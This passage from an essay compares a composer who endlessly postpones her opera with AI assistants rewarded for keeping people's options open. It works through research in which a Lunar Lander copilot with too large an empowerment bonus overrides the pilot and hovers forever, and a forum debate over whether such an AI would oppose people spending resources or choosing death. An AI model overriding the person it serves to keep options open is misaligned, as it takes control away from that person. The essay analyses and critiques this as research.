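People can also prepare too little, and nothing here shows that they generally prepare too much. Gunawardena, Friesen and Kalaycı (2025) ran an online experiment around a skill that becomes easier to improve the more a person has invested in it, so the best strategy is to invest heavily early on. Most participants invested too little, and many considered only the short term. In the model, a composer who begins after one year of training has an expected value of 19, slightly less than one who waits thirty years.

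Waiting is right while readiness is still growing quickly and the opportunity is fairly safe. In the model, with a 5 percent risk, another year is worth waiting only if it improves the opera by more than about 5.3 percent. The improvement from year 7 to year 8 is 5.3 percent, which is just enough, but the next year's is 4 percent, which is too little. A real composer can't measure her readiness this precisely, but she can ask whether last year's work made her noticeably better and whether another year like it would.

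She also needs to choose a stopping point before she reaches it. After year 8 she can always find a reason to go on, since she really will be a little better next year. The joke experiment suggests that asking how much is enough can help, at least over a few minutes. The stopping point could be a task instead of a date. She could decide to begin once she has orchestrated one complete act of somebody else's opera, a goal she can check and can't easily move.

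The model assumes that a year of preparation has value only because it makes the opera possible, which is often false. If a year with her notebooks gives the composer 2 points more than a year after the opera would, she should begin in year 10. If it gives her 5 points more, she should never begin, because waiting a year never loses her as much as 5 points. Her notebooks would then no longer be mainly preparation, and she could stop promising herself the opera.

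## Assistants rewarded for keeping a person's options open

The second composer delays herself, but a machine meant to help a person can also keep her from arriving. Some researchers train assistants, such as robots and software copilots, to keep as many options open for a person as possible. This often helps, but an assistant rewarded too heavily for keeping options open can stop her from finishing anything.

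Assistants more usually guess a person's goal from what she does and then help her reach it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) explain in *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment") how this can go wrong. People often behave in ways that the assistant's model of them doesn't predict, and their real goal may not be among those it is considering. In their example, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. If the robot guesses that she wants door B, it opens the wrong one. It would do better to open both B and C and let her choose. Opening A or D as well wouldn't give her more options, because she can't fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C.

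The robot helps her without ever finding out what she wants. Du and colleagues also imagine someone whose hallway is full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the other end, or it could move the objects so that she can walk there herself. Their method gives the second kind of help, which also leaves her free to turn back.

### Counting possibilities in bits

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* because they wanted a general measure that designers wouldn't have to rewrite for every new task.

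Suppose a person has eight buttons, and each one reliably brings about a different outcome. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If all the buttons did the same thing, it would be 0.

Reliability matters too. Suppose faulty wiring pairs up the buttons, so that pressing either button in a pair gives one of two outcomes at random. She can then choose only among four pairs, and has 2 bits. In general,

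empowerment = the maximum of [uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty that remains once we know her action]

where the maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. With good wiring this is 3 − 0, and with the faulty wiring it is 3 − 1. Because of the maximum, empowerment depends on what she *could* do, and it makes no difference whether she ever presses a button. Masny subtracts value from a life for possibilities that the person never uses, whereas empowerment counts them in full.

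The answer also depends on how far ahead we look. If we look only one step ahead, a corridor that leads to eight rooms is no better than one that leads to a wall.

Du and colleagues build this into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Their assistant's reward at each step is

reward = task reward + *c* × the person's empowerment

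The task reward covers things that don't depend on guessing the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The coefficient *c* sets how much weight the assistant gives her options compared with everything else.

### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues first tried this on a grid of squares, where a simulated person walks towards a goal and heavy blocks stand in her way. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. In the hardest version, she starts at the centre with a block on each side. Over 100 trials, they compared an assistant that raised her empowerment with several that guessed her goal:

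| Assistant | She reached the goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistants failed by pushing a block onto the goal. The simulated person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistants no further clues, so they left the block where it was. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but was slower. Guessing is the better method when an assistant has a short list of goals that includes the right one, as Du and colleagues say.

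Du and colleagues then had real people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. Most people find it very difficult. A software copilot shared the controls. It couldn't see the flags, but it remembered the player's last 20 inputs and was rewarded for landing in the right place. One version also received an empowerment bonus. True empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so as a substitute they simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the lander's final positions were spread.

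Twenty people aged 21 to 49 practised for 25 flights and then flew 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Players might have improved by playing longer, so the researchers varied which copilot came first. Players landed successfully 17 percent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the empowerment copilot. The ordinary copilot sometimes swung the lander left while the player was trying to go right. The empowerment copilot slowed the lander and kept it steady, so the player could steer it to the flags.

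The players also said the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They gave it a higher average score for letting them control the lander, 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions. So there is good evidence that the copilot helped people land, but weaker evidence that they felt more in control.

These results come from a small coefficient, *c* = 0.001. Du and colleagues found that raising it made the copilot concentrate more on stability, and that when it was too high the copilot overrode the player and hovered. They told the paper's reviewers that an assistant which mostly pursues empowerment can prevent landing altogether, and that the same problem arises whenever people have to give up empowerment to reach a goal, such as one inside a tunnel. Landing leaves the lander with one position, when high above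 the ground it could still go almost anywhere.

### Why hovering can pay

A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows how the copilot's reward can lead to this. Suppose the pilot has 3 bits of empowerment while the lander is in the air, so the assistant receives 3*c* for each step of hovering. Landing pays 10 and ends the flight. The assistant values a reward that comes one step later at 0.9 of what it would be worth now. (This number is called the discount factor.) Hovering for ever is then worth

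3*c* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3*c* ÷ 0.1 = 30*c*

Landing now is worth 10, so the assistant lets the pilot land only if *c* is below one third. At *c* = 0.3, hovering is worth 9, so the pilot lands. At *c* = 0.4, hovering is worth 12, so the assistant never lets the pilot land.

The assistant also has no reason to compromise. Hovering for one step and then landing is worth 3*c* + 9, which is more than 10 when *c* is above one third, the same threshold as before. So the assistant either lets the pilot land straight away or keeps him in the air for good, and a small change in *c* around one third can switch it from one to the other.

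When *c* is 0.4, the assistant that always hovers collects more reward than it could in any other way. Better planning would not fix this, because the fault is in the reward its designers gave it. In the EverBetter Wine case, by contrast, the drinker who always waits ends up with nothing, and she would have done better by her own standards if she had opened the bottle on any day.

Better planning can even make things worse, because the more an assistant cares about the distant future, the more an endless supply of options outweighs a single landing. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever is worth 300*c*, so the pilot lands only if *c* is below 1/30. With a discount factor of 0.999, *c* must be below 1/300.

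The real copilot's bonus measured the spread of positions instead of bits, and the real game has crashes and a time limit, so the model's one third can't be compared with the 0.001 that worked in the experiment. But the model does explain why the same bonus can help at one setting and ruin the flight at another. A little stability is good preparation for landing, and the empowerment copilot roughly doubled the success rate. Similarly, eight years of training improved the composer's prospects, but thirty years ruined them.

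### Options that people actually use

The grid and the lander are very simple worlds. Myers and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that would work in more complicated ones, which they present in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They also changed what the assistant measures, from what the person could do to how much difference her actions make given how she actually behaves. They call this effective empowerment.

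In the eight-button example, a woman who always presses the same button has 3 bits of empowerment but no effective empowerment, because her choice never varies and so can't account for any variation in what happens. If she presses two of the buttons equally often, she has 1 bit. Effective empowerment adds up these amounts over time, with later steps counting for less.

This might seem to penalize people who know what they want, since they act predictably. But the assistant doesn't know what she wants. It has to consider all the goals she might have, and from its point of view her actions vary with the goal. Myers and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about how effective empowerment relates to getting what one wants. If the assistant is sufficiently far-sighted,

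√*E* ≤ (*β* ÷ *e*) × *J*

Here *E* is effective empowerment, *J* is the person's average reward over all the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, *e* is the constant 2.718, and *β* measures how reliably she picks actions that serve her goal. If *β* is 4 and *E* is 0.64, *J* must be at least 0.54.

The theorem guarantees a minimum, and raising *E* raises the minimum. It doesn't say that *J* itself always goes up. It also needs two assumptions:

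- **Her goals are spread evenly.** She is as likely to want any one state of the world as any other.
- **She can get everywhere.** Given unlimited time, she could reach every state.

The first assumption suits a person wandering around a grid but not someone playing Lunar Lander, because nearly all players want to land and hardly any want to hover at a particular height. An assistant that serves all positions equally well on average can still fail at the position almost everyone wants.

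The second assumption leaves out most of what a person gives up by finishing. The proof uses it to conclude that, in the long run, the share of time she spends in each state doesn't depend on where she is now or what she does next. That can't be true if she dies or makes a choice she can't reverse. If she could always go back, finishing would close off nothing for good, and nobody would need to worry about committing too early.

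On the grid with two blocks, the method of Myers and colleagues learned more slowly than that of Du and colleagues but eventually did about as well. With more blocks it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, compared with 39 for one that inferred the partner's reward, 5 for the older method and 69 for random movement. In another kitchen, the assistant learned to follow its partner's lead, waiting until the partner put an onion in a pot and then adding one to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. However, the partner was always a program trained to imitate human players, so these experiments don't show how people would get on with the assistant.

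Myers and colleagues say the main risk is that empowerment may conflict with what a person wants, especially when pursuing one goal limits her ability to pursue others. Their example is a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have far fewer choices of holiday destination, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having children for this reason.

A child also brings new possibilities, and perhaps the assistant should count those, but then the answer depends on which outcomes the designers list and how far ahead they look. Parents probably don't decide by counting possibilities. Most would want the child even if the count went down.

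Earlier, Myers and colleagues compare a good assistant to a good parent, who helps a child flourish and make choices that matter instead of prescribing an outcome. The comparison fits the child better than the parents. A child still has most of her choices to make, so it makes sense to keep her options open when nobody knows what she will want. Her parents have already decided on something, which leaves them fewer options.

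An assistant could also empower one person at others' expense, as Myers and colleagues note. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that earlier work on assistance without goals mostly involved a single assistant and a single simulated user. Hovering is a problem even with one person, so it would remain if designers solved the problem of conflicts between people.

### An assistant that stops at decisions

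Rewarding empowerment doesn't always lead to hovering. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as someone types. They argue that the usual assistants write too much. A programmer accepts a long block of code, then has to find and fix the place where the assistant assumed the wrong thing.

They trained an assistant to write only the predictable part of a program and then stop. During training, a language model estimates how likely each continuation of the program is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is one half and each of the next several words has a probability of 0.9, the assistant learns to write six words and stop, because six have a combined probability of 0.53 and seven have 0.48. If the next word has a probability of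 only 0.25, it learns to write nothing and leave the choice to the programmer.

In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong conventional one. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often and deleted 26 percent less of what they had accepted.

The programmer can accept a suggestion, reject it, or finish the program, and the assistant can't stop her from finishing. That may be why keeping options open does no harm here. The lander's copilot shared the controls, so it could keep options open by overriding the pilot. The programming assistant also gets the programmer to the end sooner by doing the dull work between her decisions, and it never has a reason to keep her from deciding.

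### Whether empowerment is almost enough

Jacob Cannell makes the boldest defence of empowerment in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a post on an AI safety forum. He argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us".

Cannell's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that more knowledge, health, wealth and influence will usually help people get whatever they want in the long run. Plans for very different goals therefore have similar early stages, so an assistant can serve someone well without knowing her goal. Cannell also thinks that much of what people value, including curiosity, status and even fun, evolved because it gave our ancestors more control over their lives. He concludes that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change as people change, and that building them into a powerful AI could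 be disastrous.

Several readers disagreed. One wrote that an AI which only wants a person to be powerful would oppose her using that power, because she might spend it, and would prefer to turn her into someone who wants power for its own sake. Cannell replied that an AI trying to increase a person's ability to achieve her long-term goals has no reason to change those goals, though he conceded that it might have a reason to make her more patient. He also agreed that his proposal favours saving and investing over spending.

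Another reader described a box that scrambles whatever a person types and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her empowerment would be very high because every keystroke would make an enormous difference, but she would have no idea what to type. This is a good objection to the measure, because if the eight buttons had no labels, she would still have 3 bits of empowerment but could get what she wanted only by luck.

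Only Stephen Zhao's objection bears on finishing things. He pointed out that people don't always want to be as empowered as possible. Tourists take submarine trips to the deep sea, and protesters ask to be tied to trees. At some point, he wrote, we want to be able to commit to a decision and live with its consequences, even if that leaves us less empowered. He cited the hovering lander as evidence and concluded that empowerment isn't safe to maximize.

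Cannell replied that empowerment was only meant to cover people's long-term wants, and that an AI could learn their short-term wishes separately. He said this was why the title includes the word "almost". He thought many apparent sacrifices were exchanges. The submarine tourist, for example, gives up money but gains knowledge and a story to tell her friends. He accepted that some sacrifices are not exchanges, such as an expensive meal that someone eats at home alone.

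He argued that the lander game is too short to be informative. If the lander had limited fuel, running out meant death, and the pilot could explore for years after landing, an assistant rewarded for empowering the pilot would land.

Suppose we change the illustration so that the lander has fuel for only 20 steps of hovering and *c* is 0.4. Hovering until the fuel is nearly gone and then landing is worth about 11.8, which is still more than 10, so the pilot lands as late as possible. The fuel limit sets a deadline, and the assistant uses all the time before it.

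Now suppose the fuel is unlimited, but the pilot explores after landing, which gives him 4 bits of empowerment at every step from then on. Landing now is worth 10 + 36*c*, which is more than 30*c* whatever *c* is, so the assistant always lets him land. If exploring gave him only 2 bits, landing would be worth 10 + 18*c*, and the assistant would keep him in the air once *c* was above about 0.83.

So Cannell is right that what happens after a landing matters a great deal, and an experiment he describes supports him. In a simple grid, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained an assistant to increase another agent's choices. The assistant blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel with a reward at the end when it planned only a short way ahead, but moved out of the way when it planned further ahead.

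But under this defence, the assistant lets the pilot land because exploring comes next and offers more possibilities, and it would let him finish exploring only if something better followed. Pascal described this mistake, in which people treat every present moment as a means to a later one. The results are worst for things that come last. If an eighty-year-old composer wants to spend her final year on an opera, nothing she does afterwards will make up for the options she gives up, so empowerment alone gives the assistant no reason to help her.

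Zhao also pressed Cannell on how far ahead the assistant should look. It will hover over the person if it looks only a short way ahead, and it will never favor spending money if it looks very far ahead. Cannell had suggested using a reasonable cutoff, but Zhao doubted that anyone could say what it is. A fixed cutoff has odd effects near the boundary, and a flexible one would be hard to build.

They disagreed most sharply about a case another reader had raised, that of a person who wants to die. Dying ends every option, so an assistant that cared only about empowerment would always oppose it. Cannell thought the proposal was right about this, because wanting to die usually comes from suffering that people would prefer to be free of. That is often true, and a good assistant should try to get such a person help. But one reader objected that euthanasia is legal in several countries and is sometimes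 the moral choice. A terminally ill patient who declines another round of treatment may have thought about it for months, and an assistant that weighed only the options she had left couldn't take her reasons into account.

Cannell and Zhao ended the exchange closer than they first appeared, since both accept that an assistant needs some knowledge of what people want as well as a concern for their options. Cannell thinks empowerment is most of what is needed, while Zhao thinks it could help but is far from enough. For anyone interested in arrival, Zhao seems closer to the truth, because finishing something very often means giving up options for it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) similarly criticizes the empowerment literature in general for not accounting for whether people attain their goals.

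### The pilot and the composer

The hovering lander is much like the second composer. She avoids choosing a plot because each choice would rule out the others, and the copilot avoids landing because that would rule out every other position. Neither fails in an obvious way, since at any moment the lander is safe and able to go anywhere, and the composer is well prepared.

Her life would also score highly on a measure of empowerment. If she could write an opera from any of the eight plots she has in mind, she has 3 bits of choice about which one to write. Once she has written one, that choice is gone. An assistant that considered only this choice would advise her to keep filling notebooks.

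But the composer chooses to wait, whereas the pilot tries to land and the copilot stops him. His case is like that of the composer whose opera a censor bans, even though the copilot's reward was supposed to protect his control over what happens. So he has a complaint that the composer who waits doesn't have. Nobody has wronged her, and her friends may reasonably think that what she does with her time is up to her.

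The pilot may also get nothing from the delay. The composer enjoys her notebooks, and they might be what she wants to do. A few players might enjoy hovering, but the rest are just waiting, and the game counts running out of time as a loss.

The remedies differ too. The composer can pick a date or a task and begin, although people are not very good at keeping to such plans. The pilot can't solve his problem this way, because he was ready to land from the start. Only someone who can change the copilot or switch it off can help him.

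An assistant that gives advice would fall between the two cases. Suppose a composer has a writing program that suggests three more opera plots whenever she is about to settle on one. The suggestions are good, and she is free to ignore them. If she never writes an opera, she has chosen every delay herself, but she might have begun years earlier without the program. We can't tell from the lander or programming study how often this would happen, because the copilot could take over the controls and the programming assistant had learned to stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

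## Ways to make an assistant value completion

A copilot that keeps a pilot in the air earns the reward its designers chose. To get a different result, they have to change the reward or which parts of the job the assistant does. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but most give up some of the protection that made empowerment attractive.

### Counting the goals a person would attain

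In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham measure power by the goals a person could attain. A goal is a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained. For each goal they define a number, *C*:

- *C* = 1 if the goal already holds.
- *C* = 0 if everything has ended and the goal doesn't hold.
- Otherwise, *C* = *γ* × the average *C* of the next state.

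The discount factor *γ* is a little below 1. The average is over what might happen next if the person pursues this goal and the assistant acts as it actually will. So *C* is her chance of attaining the goal, reduced slightly for each step she has to wait. If *γ* is 0.99, a goal she is sure to reach in three steps has a *C* of 0.97. A goal the assistant will always block has a *C* of 0, even if she could easily reach it alone.

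Her power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of *C*² over all her possible goals. With eight labelled buttons that each bring about a different outcome, every *C* is about 1, so she has about 3 bits, the same as on the older measure. If the buttons have no labels, she gets what she wants one time in eight, so the sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8 and her power is −3 bits. This answers the objection about the box that scrambles whatever a person types.

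The measure also limits how many options an assistant should offer. Heitzig and Potham assume that people choose less accurately from longer menus, and calculate that the best length is about (*e*^*β* − 1) ÷ (*ζ* − 1), where *β* measures how accurately the person chooses and *ζ* is the power to which we raise *C*, which is 2 above. With *β* at 3, the best menu has 19 options. A writing program built this way would suggest up to about 19 opera plots, although with that many the composer would pick the one she wanted only about half the time. This limit is too high to help someone much if they have trouble choosing among eight.

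Heitzig and Potham's most useful result for finishing things is about confirmation. Suppose a person wants the assistant to do either A or B, and doing it ends the episode. At each step she has a 10 percent chance of pressing the wrong button. The assistant commits in advance to a number of confirmations, and if she fails to confirm, they start again. Their formula gives these values when *γ* is 0.99:

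| Confirmations after the command | Chance of ending up with the wrong action | *C* for the goal she has |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.891 |
| One | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| Two | 0.1% | 0.958 |
| Three | 0.02% | 0.941 |

The assistant should ask once and then obey. An assistant that maximizes the older measure wouldn't ask at all, because that measure ignores mistakes.

Heitzig and Potham also show that an assistant with their objective will, when it can, commit to a way of responding to commands, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. Their earlier *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) builds this in by modelling people as expecting the worst action that the assistant hasn't ruled out. A copilot could promise to land whenever the pilot asks twice. This is similar to the composer's contract with an opera house, but here the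 assistant makes the commitment.

### Delay and the far-sighted assistant

Permanent obstruction now counts as lost power, but delay still reduces power only slightly. With *γ* at 0.99, a wait of ten steps multiplies *C* by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. An assistant would accept that wait to increase the number of goals within reach from eight to ten, since 10 × 0.90² is slightly more than 8. A smaller *γ* penalizes waiting more, but it also gives less weight to goals that take a long time, such as operas.

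Heitzig and Potham observe that delaying an irreversible action leaves the person able to decide for longer, which gives the assistant a further reason to delay. They expect the assistant to obey eventually, because otherwise the person could never attain her goal. But the confirmation result assumes an assistant that gives no weight to her later power, so it doesn't show whether a far-sighted assistant would obey.

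A small example suggests that it might not. The example is invented, and Heitzig and Potham do not draw this conclusion. Suppose a pilot has eight possible goals. Seven are positions in the air, and the eighth is being on the ground. With the simplest settings of Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective, each moment adds a loss of 1 divided by the number of goals the pilot can be sure of attaining, ignoring the small discount for waiting. The assistant tries to keep the expected total loss low.

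If the assistant blocks landings, the loss is 1/7 at every moment. If it allows them, the loss is only 1/8 while he is in the air. But once he has landed, if he can't do anything else from there, the loss is 1 at every moment. The assistant doesn't know his goal, so it treats all eight as equally likely. After the pilots who want to land have done so, the average loss is

1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 1/8 = 0.23

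This is more than 1/7, which is about 0.14. An assistant that cares about the future would therefore block the landing.

The result changes if the designer's model of the world ends when the pilot lands, because the loss of 1 then counts only once. With a discount factor of 0.9 for the assistant, the expected total loss is 1.22 if it allows landings and 1.43 if it blocks them, so it lets the pilot land. Whether the assistant obeys depends on what the designer assumes happens after the landing, which is also what Cannell and Zhao were arguing about.

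The copilot's behavior also depends on how the designer lists the goals. Blocking the landing removes one of eight goals, which lowers the pilot's power by only 0.19 bits. If the designer had listed a hundred landing spots as separate goals, the copilot would be far less likely to block the landing. Heitzig and Potham recognize that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the measure, and they suggest deriving the list from the states in the model instead. For the pilot, that would still give seven positions in the air and one on the ground.

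### Adding a guess about what she wants

Almost everyone who plays Lunar Lander wants to land, and an assistant that knew this could give landing more weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest combining empowerment with goal inference in their conclusion. The assistant would start out ignorant of the person's goals, form beliefs about them from evidence, and weight each possible goal by how likely it is. Designers could adjust how quickly the assistant learns and unlearns these beliefs to choose a point between an assistant that only empowers and one that only serves the goal it has inferred.

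Suppose the copilot is 90 percent sure that the pilot wants to land. Blocking the landing then leaves only a tenth of the weighted goals within reach, so the penalty is 3.3 bits instead of 0.19. Weighting the goals also solves the problem of the far-sighted assistant. The loss is now 1 divided by the *weight* of the goals that the pilot can attain, so it is 10 at every moment the copilot blocks the landing and about 1.1 at every moment on the ground. In this example, even an assistant that gives later moments almost full weight will let the pilot land if it is more than about 38 percent sure that he wants to.

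This gives up some protection against a wrong guess. If the pilot is one of the few who want to hover, perhaps to enjoy the view, the copilot gives his favorite position a weight of about 1.4 percent, and cutting it off would lose only 0.02 bits. Heitzig and Potham avoided using beliefs about people's actual goals because goals change and the same behavior can fit several goals. A slow learning rate keeps some weight on every goal but also makes the assistant slow to help.

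The second composer says every year that she means to write an opera, but she fills notebooks instead. An assistant that goes by what she says would push her towards the opera, while one that goes by what she does would conclude that she wants to fill notebooks. More data might not settle what she wants, since she might give a mixed answer herself.

### Remembering what the work was for

Knowing that she wants an opera still wouldn't tell an assistant that she has worked towards one for ten years. Heitzig and Potham's objective leaves this out because of three axioms about time, which they regard as mostly standard:

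- **"Momentism".** The value of a course of events depends only on how much power people have at each moment from now on.
- **Independence.** If two futures give people the same power at some moment, the amount they have at that moment makes no difference to which future ranks higher.
- **Prefix independence.** Adding the same opening moment to two futures doesn't change which ranks higher.

These are close relatives of separability, the condition that made it possible to add up the periods of a life.

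Suppose two people could each finish an opera this year. One trained for ten years to write it, and the other picked up the same skills by accident. If they have the same options from now on, they count equally under the objective. Finishing what the ten years led up to adds no extra value, and an assistant that has already kept someone waiting for ten years has no more reason to hurry than it had at the beginning. Heitzig and Potham don't discuss such cases, but this follows from their axioms unless the description of the present state includes what happened earlier.

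Heitzig and Potham treat different histories of the assistant's own promises as different states, so a promise made yesterday affects what the assistant can do today. A designer could treat the history of the composer's work the same way, and list "an opera that her training led to" as a goal separate from "an opera". But under another of their axioms, neutrality, only the attainability of goals counts, not which goals they are. The opera that her training led to would then count for as much as leaving the notebooks in a drawer. So the designer would have to record the history and also give some outcomes more weight than others.

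Methods other than Heitzig and Potham's can also need to record history. Suppose a composer can write the first act of opera A or opera B, and then the second act of A or B. She wants two acts from the same opera, but doesn't mind which one. A fixed reward for each act can't express this preference, because which second act is better depends on the first. Fixed amounts couldn't produce the values of the singer's four lives for the same reason.

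David Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that the difficulty is general. A Markov reward depends only on the present state, the action taken, and the state that follows. They considered three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a ranking of ways of behaving, or a ranking of whole sequences of events. In each case, Markov rewards can express many tasks, but not all.

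Rewards that depend on the episode's history avoid this. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte et al., 2022) describes rewards based on a small record of what has happened so far. For the two operas, the record only has to include which first act the composer wrote, and the matching second act then earns the reward.

The memory is easy to design here because the task is so clear. For a life, somebody has to decide what to record and which sequences to reward. Philosophers who think later events redeem earlier efforts disagree about which events do so. A designer who counts the third composer's music school as a use of her training would need a different rule from one who counts only the opera. A rule that rewards finishing what people have started could also keep them at projects they would be better off dropping.

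### Paying for changes in empowerment

A simpler approach keeps the older measure of empowerment and pays for changes in it instead of its level. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the relevant theorem in 1999. Give each state a number, called its potential, and add to the reward at each step

*γ* × potential of the next state − potential of the present state

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem that this addition to the reward never changes which ways of behaving are best. Apart from changes of scale, it is also the only kind of addition based on moves between states that is guaranteed to have this property in every task.

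It works because the additions cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that over *T* steps they add up to *γ*^*T* times the potential of the last state, minus the potential of the first. If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, and the second is the same whatever the assistant does.

In the hovering example, the reward for landing was 10, the pilot had 3 bits in the air, and the discount factor was 0.9. Let the potential be 3*c* in the air and 0 after landing.

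- Landing now is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 3*c*, which is 10 − 3*c*.
- Hovering adds 0.9 × 3*c* − 3*c*, or −0.3*c*, at each step. For ever, this comes to −3*c*.

The difference is exactly 10, the reward for landing, so the copilot lands for any value of *c*. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that when episodes are finite, the potential has to be zero in every final state. Otherwise, a lander still in the air when time runs out keeps a bonus that a landed one doesn't get.

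But because the new bonus can't change the best behavior, it can't correct that behavior when the task reward is wrong. Suppose the copilot guesses the wrong pad, so that its task reward is 10 for landing where the pilot doesn't want to be. With the original bonus and *c* at 0.4, it would at least keep him in the air. With the new one, it lands him on the wrong pad, however large *c* is. Du and colleagues wanted empowerment because an assistant's guess might be wrong, and the new bonus doesn't protect against that. It can still help with learning, since it guides the assistant while it explores. A real copilot never learns the best behavior perfectly, so the bonus might make it fly more steadily.

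Leaving out *γ* gives a compromise. If the bonus is the new potential minus the old one, hovering earns nothing and landing is worth 10 − 3*c*. The penalty for the options the pilot gives up applies once instead of at every step from then on. The copilot then lands if *c* is below 3⅓. This threshold is ten times the original and no longer depends on how much the copilot cares about the future. The bonus can still discourage moves that waste options, but too large a *c* prevents landing, as before.

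### Handing over at the decisions

The last design avoids most of this arithmetic by limiting what the assistant does. Ellis and colleagues used a method they call Empower to train a programming assistant that writes the predictable part of a program and leaves the next decision to the programmer.

In the Empower user study, each participant worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 percent) preferred Empower. The reported probability of getting this result by chance, 0.015, counts only results in Empower's favor, and counting both directions doubles it to 0.03. Only eleven participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be luck.

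Empower also made fewer and shorter suggestions than the conventional assistant. It made about 208 per person, averaging 44 characters, and people accepted 8.1 percent of them. The conventional assistant made about 333, averaging 82 characters, and people accepted 6.2 percent. Each person therefore accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the conventional assistant, but people preferred Empower.

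None of these measures shows whether the work gets finished. To test that, Ellis and colleagues replaced the person with a language model and gave it 554 competition problems. The model could write at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, for at most fifty turns, and it succeeded only if its program passed every test. In the best pairing of models, it solved 28 percent of the problems with Empower, 10 percent with an assistant trained to write the next twenty tokens, and 17 percent with that same assistant given no extra training. In the weakest pairing, it solved 22 percent with Empower and 17 percent with the assistant trained to write twenty tokens.

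The abstract of the October 2025 version gives an average improvement of 192 percent over a conventionally trained assistant. Its results section gives improvements of 31 to 191 percent over the twenty-token assistant, with an average of about 108 percent across the six pairings. The abstract of the 2026 version, which Ellis and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the user study but not the simulation. Stopping at decisions seems to have helped the simulated programmer finish, by an amount that depends heavily on the models. The limit on turns may have exaggerated the benefit, since a programmer who kept rejecting bad suggestions could run out of turns before finishing the program. Ellis and colleagues warn that real code often differs a good deal from competition problems.

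The design relies on the person to make the decisions. A programmer with fifteen minutes to solve a problem will make them. The second composer gets stuck when she has to choose a plot, which is the point where this assistant would stop. It could copy out the orchestral parts once she had written something, but it wouldn't get her to start.

An assistant trained on the composer's pages might even help her put things off. Ellis and colleagues expect their method to work for writing, and for agents that notice when a person would predictably take some action and take it for her. After sixty years of notebooks, the composer is most likely to write another sketch next, so the assistant would offer to write it.
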